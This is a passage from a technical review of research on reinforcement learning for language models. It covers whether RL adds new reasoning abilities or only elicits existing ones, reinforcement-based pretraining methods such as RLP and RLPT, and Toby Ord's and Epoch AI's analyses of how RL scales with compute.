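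It's less clear how many real tasks offer the same opportunity. Software can easily run a program on many test cases and award partial credit, but Sun and colleagues note that grading intermediate steps in mathematics takes a lot of resources. The new skills also had limits. In a separate task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions and combinations of familiar features, though they succeeded less often as complexity grew. They mostly failed when a problem required a new kind of solution.

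The success with combinations differs from the failures in *OMEGA*, even though both tests trained skills separately. The bouncing-ball skills may be easier to combine, because a program can often handle a rotating box and a rotating ball in separate pieces of code. *OMEGA* also found that combination works better when the skills are closely related.

### Longer training

Some optimists argue that the negative results come from stopping training too early. For NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A frozen copy of the model served as a reference to limit how far it drifted during training. When training became unstable or stopped helping, they replaced this copy with a newer one and continued. Average scores rose by 14.7 points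 in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on the logic puzzles.

The puzzle result is weaker evidence of improved reasoning than it looks. The puzzles required an answer between particular tags, and the original model consistently used a different format, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. A model that could solve 60% of a set of puzzles but used the right format only a tenth of the time would score 6%, and fixing the format alone would add 54 points. Formatting can't account for all of the gains, but with such a weak baseline it is impossible to tell how much reasoning improved. On some of the harder puzzle types, the model often made no meaningful progress, and the researchers suspect that it lacked the necessary skills or knowledge.

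The report also doesn't compare the models at large k, so it doesn't show whether the abilities were new. Sun and colleagues describe a related NVIDIA study, ProRL, as evidence that long training expands what a model can solve, particularly on puzzles with shapes made of letters. The NVIDIA report and its follow-up, discussed below, are evidence of how far scores can rise when a model gets one attempt per problem.

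The follow-up, by Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, started from a model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps. They increased the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512 and compared this with continuing as before:

| Training | Extra hours | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
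| 512 attempts per problem | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

So the plateau came partly from the training recipe. However, the longest run used about 11,000 GPU-hours on 64 GPUs to add between 1.3 and 2.2 points per subject, so returns had clearly diminished for a model this small.

Liu, Lu and colleagues also offer a mechanism that could explain the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw. Probabilities must add up to one, so when training makes the sampled correct answers more likely, other answers can become less likely, including correct ones that weren't sampled. A correct solution with a 2% probability is missing from the sample 72% of the time with 16 attempts, but only 0.003% of the time with 512. In the team's simulation of single-token choices, very large samples eliminated the loss of correct options. But they report only pass@1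 for real language models, so they haven't shown that rare solutions survive in those models.

### The edge of competence

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tried to reconcile these findings by controlling everything the model learned. They generated arithmetic word problems and measured difficulty by the number of operations required. For example, suppose a zoo has 3 elephants, twice as many monkeys as elephants, and 4 more birds than monkeys. Finding the total takes four operations: 2 × 3 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10, 3 + 6 = 9 and 9 + 10 = 19.

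The researchers pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations. They then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems from different difficulty ranges and tested them on problems with up to 20 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Beyond that range, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds abilities when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the model's "edge of competence", meaning difficult but within reach.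 They suggest choosing problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves when given many attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves.

The first half of this result follows partly from the experiment's design, because the base model's pass@128 was already close to 100% within the pretraining range and had almost no room to rise. The gains on longer problems are more informative, and they are consistent with the 20-step example above.

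Another experiment tested whether skills carry over to a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. The reinforcement learning data was split equally between the two settings, but the pretraining data included only the simplest problems from the second. Reinforcement learning failed in the second setting when those problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When they made up 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

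A 1% threshold would be 150 billion of the 15 trillion tokens reportedly used for Llama 3, far more than exist on most specialised subjects. If the absolute number of examples matters instead of the share, frontier models easily pass the threshold for many subjects. The experiment kept total pretraining fixed, so it can't show whether the share or the absolute number matters.

Mid-training helped as well. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. Giving reinforcement learning 20% of the compute produced the best pass@1 on problems of that length. Larger shares worked better on longer problems, where combining the stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. A developer who wants reliable performance on familiar work may therefore need less reinforcement learning than one who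 wants the model to solve harder problems.

### Random rewards and contaminated tests

A model's score can rise during reinforcement learning even if it learns nothing new from the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the training must have brought out something the models could already do, such as laying out their work more productively. This is good evidence for the elicitation view in those models.

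Zhang and colleagues note that Qwen models respond to reinforcement learning much more strongly than Llama models, and think mid-training is a likely reason. The experiments by Yue's team, Sun's team and NVIDIA all rely heavily on Qwen models or their derivatives, although Yue's team found the same pattern in Llama. A control run with random rewards would make most claims about new abilities more convincing. This control matters less for the Manufactoria puzzles, where even correct rewards for complete solutions failed until the model had trained with partial credit.

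If a test's problems appeared in the pretraining data, its results can understate or overstate what reinforcement learning adds. A base model that has seen a problem may recall the answer once in 100 attempts, which inflates its pass@k and makes the trained model's success look like mere elicitation. Reinforcement learning may then make the recall more reliable, which inflates the gain in pass@1. The synthetic tasks avoid this contamination. Yue and colleagues reduced it in coding by using problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, and the base model still caught up with the trained model.

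### Which findings conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers test models on different problems. In their post on the string experiments, Yuan and colleagues argue that the sceptical pass@k results hold only where the base model already does well, and the results of Zhang and colleagues support this. If a base model solves nearly every problem within 128 attempts, no training method can raise its pass@128 by much.

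This explains why scores didn't improve on easy tests, but not why trained models fell behind their base models. It also doesn't fully explain the AIME results, because the base models still had room to improve there. Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32, which helped only slightly. They also made the trained model's answers more varied, but it still trailed the base model at large k. The loss of rare solutions therefore seems to be a real side effect of common training recipes. Shen and colleagues found a milder version in chess, where pass@16 stayed nearly flat for larger models even as some previously improbable correct moves became likely.

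The Manufactoria result and the gains on longer arithmetic problems directly contradict the broader claim that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can do, at least if the limit is defined by whether a model can succeed within 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues restricted their conclusion to current methods and suggested that more training, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might change it. Partial credit and carefully chosen problems are improvements of that general kind.

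Evidence from larger models is thinner. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports tests on models with up to 30 billion parameters. The researchers joined pairs of existing problems, so that the model needed the first answer to solve the second, and used them for reinforcement learning. They then tested the models on chains of three problems and compared them with models trained on ordinary problems:

| Parameters | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on joined problems |
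|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These success rates are averaged over eight attempts, so they estimate pass@1. They show that learning to combine steps carries over to longer chains in models much bigger than the synthetic ones, but not whether the base models could have solved the same chains with hundreds of attempts.

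Outsiders usually can't compare a frontier model with its base model because developers rarely release the base model. The closest frontier evidence is Meta's report that pass@16 rose during Muse Spark's training, but in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base model often needed more than 16 attempts to catch up with the trained model.

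## Experiments that put reasoning into pretraining

Shen and colleagues treated pretraining and reinforcement learning as separate stages that share one budget. Other researchers have tried to merge the stages, partly because problems with checkable answers are scarce. If a model could be rewarded for reasoning about ordinary pretraining text, it would have almost unlimited material to train on.

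### How RLP rewards a thought

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, describe NVIDIA's version of this idea. The model reads the beginning of a document and writes a chain of thought about what comes next. It then gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The reward for the thought is

r = log p(token | text so far, thought) − log q(token | text so far)

Here p is the probability the model gives the true token after writing the thought, and q is the probability given by a reference copy that writes no thought. After each training step, the reference copy's parameters move 0.1% of the way towards the model's new parameters. If the copy were frozen, the model would increasingly outperform it as training continued, and could then be rewarded even for useless thoughts.

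In a summary of the work, Hatamizadeh and colleagues use a sentence about how plants, algae and bacteria make food, in which the next token is "sunlight". Suppose the reference copy gives "sunlight" a probability of 20%, and the model writes four thoughts. These thoughts and probabilities are invented:

| Thought | Probability of "sunlight" | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis runs on energy from the sun | 70% | +1.25 | +1.58 |
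| The sentence needs a source of energy | 30% | +0.41 | +0.45 |
| This is a biology text | 20% | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Many bacteria live on chemicals | 5% | −1.39 | −1.94 |

The first reward is log(0.70 / 0.20) = 1.25. Each thought's score is its reward minus the group's mean reward of 0.07, with the difference multiplied by 4/3 to correct for including the thought's own reward in the mean. Training then makes the tokens of the first two thoughts more probable and those of the last two less probable. This training doesn't include the usual next-token loss.

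Unlike right-or-wrong rewards, these rewards almost never tie within a group, so the model can learn from nearly every group. But the method takes a lot of compute. NVIDIA's model wrote 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, or up to about 33,000 tokens in total, to predict a single token of text. The researchers therefore applied the reward to only one randomly chosen token per document.

### NVIDIA's results at equal compute

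Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RLP on 1 billion tokens of text raised its average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, a relative gain of 19%. Continued pretraining (more ordinary next-token training) on the same tokens reached 30.9%, so the RLP score was 17% higher in relative terms.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues call this baseline "compute-matched" in their summary, but it matches only the amount of text. The baseline wrote no thoughts, so it used far less compute. A separate experiment on the same model comes closer to a fair test:

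| Training | Input tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 34.2% |
| Continued pretraining, equal text | 170 million | 35.0% |
| Continued pretraining, equal compute | 6 billion | 38.0% |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.4% |

When compute is matched, RLP's lead falls from 8.3 points to 5.3, but the match is only approximate. The researchers count each generated token as one training token, about 6N operations, and argue that this overstates RLP's compute because generating a token takes only 2N. But the model must also train on the generated tokens, which takes about 6N more per token, so RLP may have used up to a third more compute than the baseline. The baseline also had a very low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), which may have kept it from getting the full benefit of 6 billion tokens.

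The most striking result comes from Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, whose average rose from 42.81% to 61.32%. The researchers applied RLP for 250 million tokens to a version already trained on 19.8 trillion, while the baseline continued ordinary pretraining up to 20 trillion. The baseline used more compute. Assuming the same ratio as in the smaller experiment, the RLP phase took about as much compute as 9 billion tokens of ordinary training, and the baseline had about 200 billion extra tokens. However, there was no control run in which the earlier version received ordinary training on RLP's text, so the choice of text could explain part of the gain.

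The baseline's scores are also suspiciously low. It got 25.3% on GPQA, a four-option science test, which is about what guessing would give. An even earlier version, after 4 trillion tokens, got 11.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test where guessing would also give 25%. A model can hardly score that far below chance unless the grading software can't parse many of its answers. RLP probably taught these models a good deal about how to format answers, which ordinary post-training also teaches.

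After both 12-billion-parameter models went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, RLP's lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. On science questions, the RLP model led when each model gave its most probable answer, but the baseline led 66.9% to 64.8% when the researchers averaged over four random samples.

RLP also raised the average of a stronger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, from 60.7% to 65.0%, but that experiment had no continued-pretraining baseline. The only test at equal compute therefore used a 1.7-billion-parameter model before post-training.

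### Predicting a word or a sentence

Microsoft researchers had proposed a simpler reward a few months earlier. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model reasons and then writes its prediction of the next token. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the text and 0 otherwise. In the example above, a thought that raised the probability of "sunlight" from 20% to 30% would always earn a positive reward from RLP, but with Microsoft's method it would earn nothing about 70% of the time.

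Dong and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, using a smaller model to pick out the tokens that were hard to predict. On the easiest of three test sets, the original model predicted 41.6% of tokens correctly when it answered directly and only 3.3% when it reasoned first. Training raised accuracy with reasoning to 45.1%, which is 3.5 points above the original model's direct predictions, but the trained model has to write a chain of thought before every token it predicts.

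The paper has no useful equal-compute baseline. Continued pretraining on the same problems lowered the model's score on a separate reasoning test from 51.2% to 10.7%, which suggests that it damaged the model's tendency to write out its reasoning. NVIDIA compared the two methods on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the same number of rewarded tokens, and RLP scored 42.9% against 35.7% for the other method. NVIDIA developed RLP, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

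*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes RLPT, a Tencent method in which a model reasons about a passage and then writes the next sentence, or fills in a missing sentence between two known parts. A second language model compares the prediction with the real text and gives a reward of 1 if the meaning matches. At first, the prediction had to cover exactly the next sentence, but the model often wrote several sentences' worth at once. The researchers then accepted any prediction that matched the beginning of the real continuation, and training improved.

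Li, Li and colleagues tested RLPT on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters that had already had some instruction fine-tuning. It raised Qwen3-4B's score from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA and from 20.6% to 27.2% on AIME 2024. The baseline is the same model before RLPT, so these gains include the effect of the extra compute. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems brought the same starting model to 27.6% on AIME, about the same as RLPT. In the conference version of the paper (2026), they report gains for Qwen3-8B-Base of 4.6% in continued pretraining and 3.4% after post-training.

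These leads mostly shrink once both models receive ordinary reasoning training:

| Method and comparison | Lead before (points) | Lead after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RLP, 1.7 billion parameters, against continued pretraining on equal text | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| RLP, 12 billion parameters, against longer pretraining | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| RLPT, 4 billion parameters, AIME 2024, against no RLPT | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Microsoft's method, 14 billion parameters, against no such training | 5.1 | 5.6 |

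The exception is weak evidence, because Dong and colleagues used only 256 problems for the later training and 200 for the test. During post-training, the RLP model improves less than the other models, although NVIDIA describes RLP's gains as compounding with that training. Models evidently learn some things early from these methods that they would have learned from reasoning training anyway.

### A much cheaper way to use the same text

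A fairer baseline would train the model on the same text with the effective method that takes the least compute. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, tested such a baseline on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a 30-billion-parameter model. They trained the model to imitate a mix of 421,000 brief mathematics solutions that showed no reasoning and 152,000 long chains of thought from a DeepSeek model. They compared this baseline with methods similar to Microsoft's and Tencent's, and then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

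The mixture averaged 67.4% on six competition tests. The Microsoft-style method averaged 64.2% and the Tencent-style method 63.6%, although each took more than 60 times as many GPU-hours. Ignoring the brief solutions gave about 59%, so the text was useful, but the model didn't need reinforcement learning to benefit from it. Adding either method on top of the mixture brought no further gain.

Tang and colleagues also investigated the cause of this result. Microsoft's method rewards the model only for predicting tokens it is uncertain about, on the theory that these require reasoning. They found that the model predicted nearly half of these tokens correctly without reasoning, and that its thoughts shrank during training into a few repetitive templates.

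Before the final reinforcement learning, the mixture had the worst average over nine tests, 27.5%, while every other model scored between 46% and 49%. Afterwards, it had the best average, 61.1%. Reinforcement learning had fixed a clash between the two styles of text that hurt the model's earlier answers. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons that stop before reasoning training, including NVIDIA's equal-compute test. Tang and colleagues did not test RLP, and RLP's finer-grained reward might do better.

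### Reasoning text in ordinary pretraining

Developers can also change the pretraining text without changing the training objective. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each, so all four used the same amount of pretraining compute. The baseline was trained on a general mixture of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, 20% of the tokens were questions with worked answers.

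After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the models with reasoning text in pretraining led by 19% on hard tests, and the baseline did not catch up even with heavier fine-tuning. During pretraining, a large, varied collection of reasoning text worked better than a small, carefully chosen one. Quality mattered more during fine-tuning, where additional training on text of mixed quality lowered mathematics scores.

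This is the strongest evidence that reasoning belongs in pretraining, although the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of when a model sees reasoning text from the effect of how much it sees. Pretraining included 200 billion tokens of reasoning text. Fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples of at most about 32,000 tokens, and most were presumably much shorter, so the baseline probably saw far less reasoning text in total. Some of the reasoning text also came from stronger models, so the gain may be partly distillation, which Yue and colleagues found can give a model abilities that its base version lacks.

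Mid-training is a compromise that takes fewer resources, since it adds such text only near the end of pretraining. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens rich in science, mathematics and code. The guide cites OctoThinker, a study in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved Qwen but failed on Llama. Like Zhang and colleagues, the guide attributes the difference to Qwen's mid-training. Llama models don't always fail to improve, though, since Tan and colleagues got steady improvement from them.

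*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) shows how hard it is to prove that mid-training makes later reinforcement learning more effective. After fine-tuning, a model with 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored 63.2% on software repairs, compared with 61.2% for one without mid-training. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the scores were 63.0% and 60.4%. The mid-trained model was still ahead, but neither model had improved, and the researchers acknowledge that the run was too short to show whether mid-training increases the gains from reinforcement learning. *EvoLM* and the experiments by Bansal's team are better evidence that it does, though only in small models.

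### Starting reinforcement learning early

Bansal and colleagues kept both ordinary objectives but started reinforcement learning at different points in the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model. From 10 billion tokens on (half the Chinchilla-optimal amount), reinforcement learning alone worked as well on school-level word problems as the standard fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though the model had never seen a worked solution.

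On harder problems, direct reinforcement learning matched fine-tuning only in the model pretrained on extra mathematical text. With about 23 worked solutions per problem, fine-tuning alone beat reinforcement learning at pass@8 and pass@32. But fine-tuning lowered scores on general tests by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

The researchers combined the two methods by averaging, at each step, an update from rewards and one from worked solutions. This produced the best pass@32 of any recipe with a single solution per problem, but a lower pass@1 than either method alone.

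A developer who wanted to mix reinforcement learning into pretraining would also need to know whether the gains from reinforcement learning last through the rest of pretraining. These experiments didn't test that, because reinforcement learning always came last.

### A new scaling law or better recipes?

Microsoft and Tencent both present scaling curves. At Microsoft, Dong and colleagues fit a power law to six measurements of one model, taken between 100 and 1,200 training steps, a twelvefold range of compute. The power law fits well, but it has three adjustable constants and predicts next-token accuracy rather than success at tasks. At Tencent, Li and colleagues plot test scores against training tokens. Neither team plots a matching curve for ordinary training with the same compute, so readers can't tell whether either method improves faster with compute than ordinary training does.

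NVIDIA's data show no clear benefit from running RLP on more tokens. Six RLP runs on 170 million tokens each, with different kinds of text, averaged between 41.4% and 43.4%. A run on 1 billion tokens of a general pretraining mixture averaged 40.9%. Because the texts differ, this doesn't prove that RLP stops improving with more tokens, but forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from these runs.

For now, these recipes are improvements at small scale, and adopting one would most likely produce a modest level shift. Showing a slope change would require testing several model sizes, each against an equal-compute baseline, and comparing scores after reasoning training.

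Compute also limits how widely a developer could use RLP. At NVIDIA's ratio of 35 to 1, applying it to 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus would take about a third as much compute as all of ordinary pretraining. RLP might be worthwhile as a late phase, but hardly as a replacement for next-token prediction.

Developers of large models use mid-training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* names Meta's Llama 3, MiMo and MAI-Thinking-1 as examples. There is weaker evidence that developers use the reward-based methods. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Tencent all train their own models, so their papers on these methods show some serious interest, but the papers describe experiments, not the training of a flagship product.

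Reasoning text in pretraining makes developers' announcements harder to interpret. If a developer credits a new model's improvement to better pretraining, but some of the pretraining text came from an earlier reasoning model, part of that improvement comes from the reinforcement learning used to train the earlier model. A forecaster who adds the gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning together will count that part twice.

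## Re-analyses of published benchmark curves

Outsiders can't afford controlled experiments on frontier models, but they can measure the slopes of the curves that developers publish. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford did this in 2025 and concluded that reinforcement learning scales much worse than inference compute, and that developers will soon be unable to afford much more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, published a detailed reply in February 2026.

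### From two slopes to a factor of 10,000

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) begins with OpenAI's two charts of o1's AIME scores. On the inference chart, Ord reads a rise from about 20% to about 80% as compute increases a hundredfold. On the training chart, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the score from about 33% to about 66%. A tenfold increase therefore adds about 30 points for inference and 16 or 17 for reinforcement learning.

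Ord treats the slope for reinforcement learning as half the slope for inference compute, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain. Matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute, which is two tenfold increases, therefore takes four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much.

Ord also reproduces a later version of the charts with relative numbers on the compute axes. These numbers confirm that both axes cover a factor of about 100, which is enough to compare the slopes.

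The factor depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through Ord's two training scores gives about 4,300, and a logistic S-curve between 0% and 100% gives about 11,000. OpenAI's launch video for o3 provides a second check. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, which gives 7,400 with a straight line and 4,500 with an S-curve. So 10,000 is a reasonable round number for this exam, if slightly high.

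Ord has broader evidence for the inference slope than for the training slope. He finds a similar inference slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another AIME-style test and for several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, though he acknowledges that some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly. His reinforcement learning training curves come from only one developer and one kind of exam.

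He therefore also compares released models on other tests. By his reading, o3 matched o1's scores at about a third of the cost, and GPT-5 matched o3 on software repairs and science questions with about a third of the tokens. If each model had ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before, then a tenfold increase raises scores about as much as tripling the amount of thinking, as the slopes predict. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had, so that comparison can't confirm the relationship. Newer models also benefit from other improvements, which would make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is.

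### Thin data and better recipes

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord reads his slopes from few points. Small misreadings can change the straight-line estimate substantially. If the true gains on the o1 charts were 57 points for inference and 36 for training, instead of 60 and 33, the estimate would fall from 4,300 to about 1,500. Errors of the same size in the other direction would raise it to about 16,000.

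Epoch AI's stronger objection is that training methods have probably improved since o3. It cites small-scale experiments in which a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. If frontier developers had doubled their slope, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would add as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute, and Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to about 100. A recipe that saved a constant share of compute would leave the factor unchanged, because it would shift the curve without making it steeper.

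Nobody outside the developers knows which kind of improvement they have made. Epoch AI argues, plausibly, that OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its training costs. But Epoch AI has no newer training curve from a frontier model to compare with Ord's.

### From 10,000 to 1,000,000

Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Ord estimates that a gain similar to one generation's, from reinforcement learning alone, would take 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

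The o1 and o3 charts don't compare anything with pretraining, so they can't support this step by themselves. Ord takes the conversion rate between training compute and inference compute from two older studies. He reads both as showing that using 100 times as much training compute has about the same effect as using 1,000 times as much inference compute. He then uses his first result to convert those three tenfold increases in inference compute into six tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute.

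Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 small neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The program, AlphaZero, searches a tree of possible moves before it plays, so Jones could vary inference compute by changing the tree's size. Ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much inference compute. At that rate, 100 times as much training compute would replace about 225 times as much inference compute, well short of 1,000 times.

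*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), published by Epoch AI, covers several techniques, including tree search and repeated sampling. For tasks that involve sequential reasoning or break down into easier parts, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute could replace 100 times as much training compute. Ord uses the top of this range. Their study overlaps with Jones's, since they replicated and extended Jones's Hex experiments to study tree search.

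In an earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which the research organisation Forethought published, Ord read the same studies more loosely. He wrote that ten times as much inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. Combining each exchange rate with his rule for reinforcement learning gives very different results:

| Exchange rate | Inference worth 100x training | Reinforcement learning worth one GPT generation |
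|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low end | 100x | 10,000x |
| Jones | 225x | about 50,000x |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, high end (Ord's choice) | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
| Ord's earlier range | 100x to 10,000x | 10,000x to 100,000,000x |

The figure of 1,000,000 is an extrapolation, not a measurement. It applies an exchange rate that predates reasoning models, and comes partly from a board game, to slopes from a mathematics exam. The trade-off is also limited, because most of the techniques that Villalobos and Atkinson measured could substitute for only a 10- to 40-fold increase in training. A developer would usually have to combine techniques to match a 100-fold increase.

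Even the lowest figure in the table is out of reach for a developer that already uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord illustrates his own estimate with xAI, which would have to replace each of the 200,000 GPUs in its cluster with five data centres the size of the whole cluster. At the table's lowest figure, a factor of 10,000, xAI would still need about 2 billion GPUs. The lower figure makes more difference when judging past progress. OpenAI's o3 chart already covers a 10,000-fold increase, which would be worth a full GPT generation at the lower figure and two thirds of one by Ord's estimate.

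### One bit after thousands of tokens

Ord offers a theoretical reason for the poor scaling in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token of pretraining text could carry at most about 16 bits of information. Ord estimates that it provides about 3 bits once the model can predict most text fairly well.

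A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt. Ord assumes that models like o1 use more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so each token of pretraining provides at least 30,000 times as much information as a token of reasoning training. For long tasks that need a million tokens, the ratio is 3,000,000. The reward averages close to one bit only when the success rate is about 50%, and at a success rate of 5% it averages 0.29 bits.

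These are limits on what a model could learn, and Ord acknowledges that they are a poor guide to how useful the information is. Much of what a model learns from web text, such as the wording of a hasty comment, has almost no value to users. Rewards for partial success could also provide more than one bit. The 13-number experiment by Morris and colleagues suggests that a small amount of relevant information can have a large effect.

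Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in the tasks a developer trains on but little improvement elsewhere. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics barely helped with coding or science. If Ord is right, scores on tests that developers target will increasingly overstate general progress. Epoch AI notes that developers have since put much of their effort into applying reinforcement learning to new domains, which could broaden the gains without improving transfer between domains.

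### Growing answers and the shallow slope

In the forum discussion of Ord's essay on scaling, a commenter pointed out that the information argument doesn't explain the slope. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount, its line on a logarithmic chart would sit further to the right but be equally steep. A shallower slope requires information to become scarcer as training continues. Ord agreed that his explanation didn't quite have the right shape.

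They then found a mechanism that does, which is that training steps take more compute as answers get longer. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number:

100 times as much compute → 10 times as many steps

If each tenfold increase in steps adds the same number of points, the slope against compute is half as steep as the slope against steps.

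DeepSeek-R1's training roughly fits this pattern, with average answer length growing from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. The effect is a little weaker than in the simple formula because the answers didn't start at zero length. Training for 8,000 steps took about 51 times as much compute as training for 800, which would reduce the slope by about 40%.

The commenter also expected overfitting to matter less as developers spend more on problems to train on. Overall, he guessed that reinforcement learning needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases as pretraining for the same gain, whereas Ord's estimate implies three times as many. If the commenter is right, a gain the size of a GPT generation would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

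Developers can partly control this effect by limiting answer length, as Meta did when it penalised long thinking in Muse Spark. But the longer answers may also produce much of the improvement. If o1's answers became ten times as long over the hundredfold increase in compute on its training chart, the added length could explain nearly all of the 33-point gain, because a tenfold increase in compute on its inference chart adds about 30 points. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how answer length changed during that run, so this is only a possibility. If it is right, limiting answer length would save training compute but lose most of the gain.

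### How much comes from longer thinking

Ord tried to separate the effects of training and longer answers in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He drew a trend line through Claude Sonnet 3.7's scores at several answer lengths and compared it with the score of an earlier Anthropic model, which he assumed was Sonnet 3.7's base model. The gap between the earlier model's score and the line at the same answer length is the direct gain from training, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

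| Test | Direct gain from training (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problems in MATH | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| AIME-style mathematics | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had previously used the same data to suggest an even split. They credited training with all the improvement that remained when the reasoning model's thinking mode was turned off. Ord's method is better on this point, because even with thinking mode off, the model wrote about twice as much as the earlier one.

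However, Ord's table doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused only a small part of the improvement. Training also taught the model to write answers up to 30 times as long, and the data don't include the earlier model's performance at that length. If longer answers wouldn't have helped the earlier model, the improvement depended on both the training and the extra tokens, and we can't assign a percentage to each. Ord's split is more useful for estimating costs, since users must pay for the extra tokens every time they use the model.

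The result also comes from one pair of models in the first generation of reasoning models. Ord says that comparing successive generations would be more important, and that outsiders lack the data to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### The end of the low base

Reinforcement learning has been a bargain despite its shallow slope, because developers started with so little of it. If it makes up a share s of training compute, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total by

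(1 − s) + 10s = 1 + 9s

| Share of training compute before the increase | Total after increasing reinforcement learning tenfold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09x |
| 10% | 1.9x |
| 25% | 3.25x |
| 50% | 5.5x |
| 90% | 9.1x |

Two tenfold increases in reasoning-training compute raise its share of total training compute from 1% to about half and together roughly double the total. A third tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, although by Ord's reading it improves performance no more than either of the first two.

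This is the strongest part of Ord's argument because it hardly depends on the slopes. Any method that starts with a tiny share of the budget can grow quickly for a while. A forecaster who extends that growth past the point where the method takes up most of the budget will predict too much progress.

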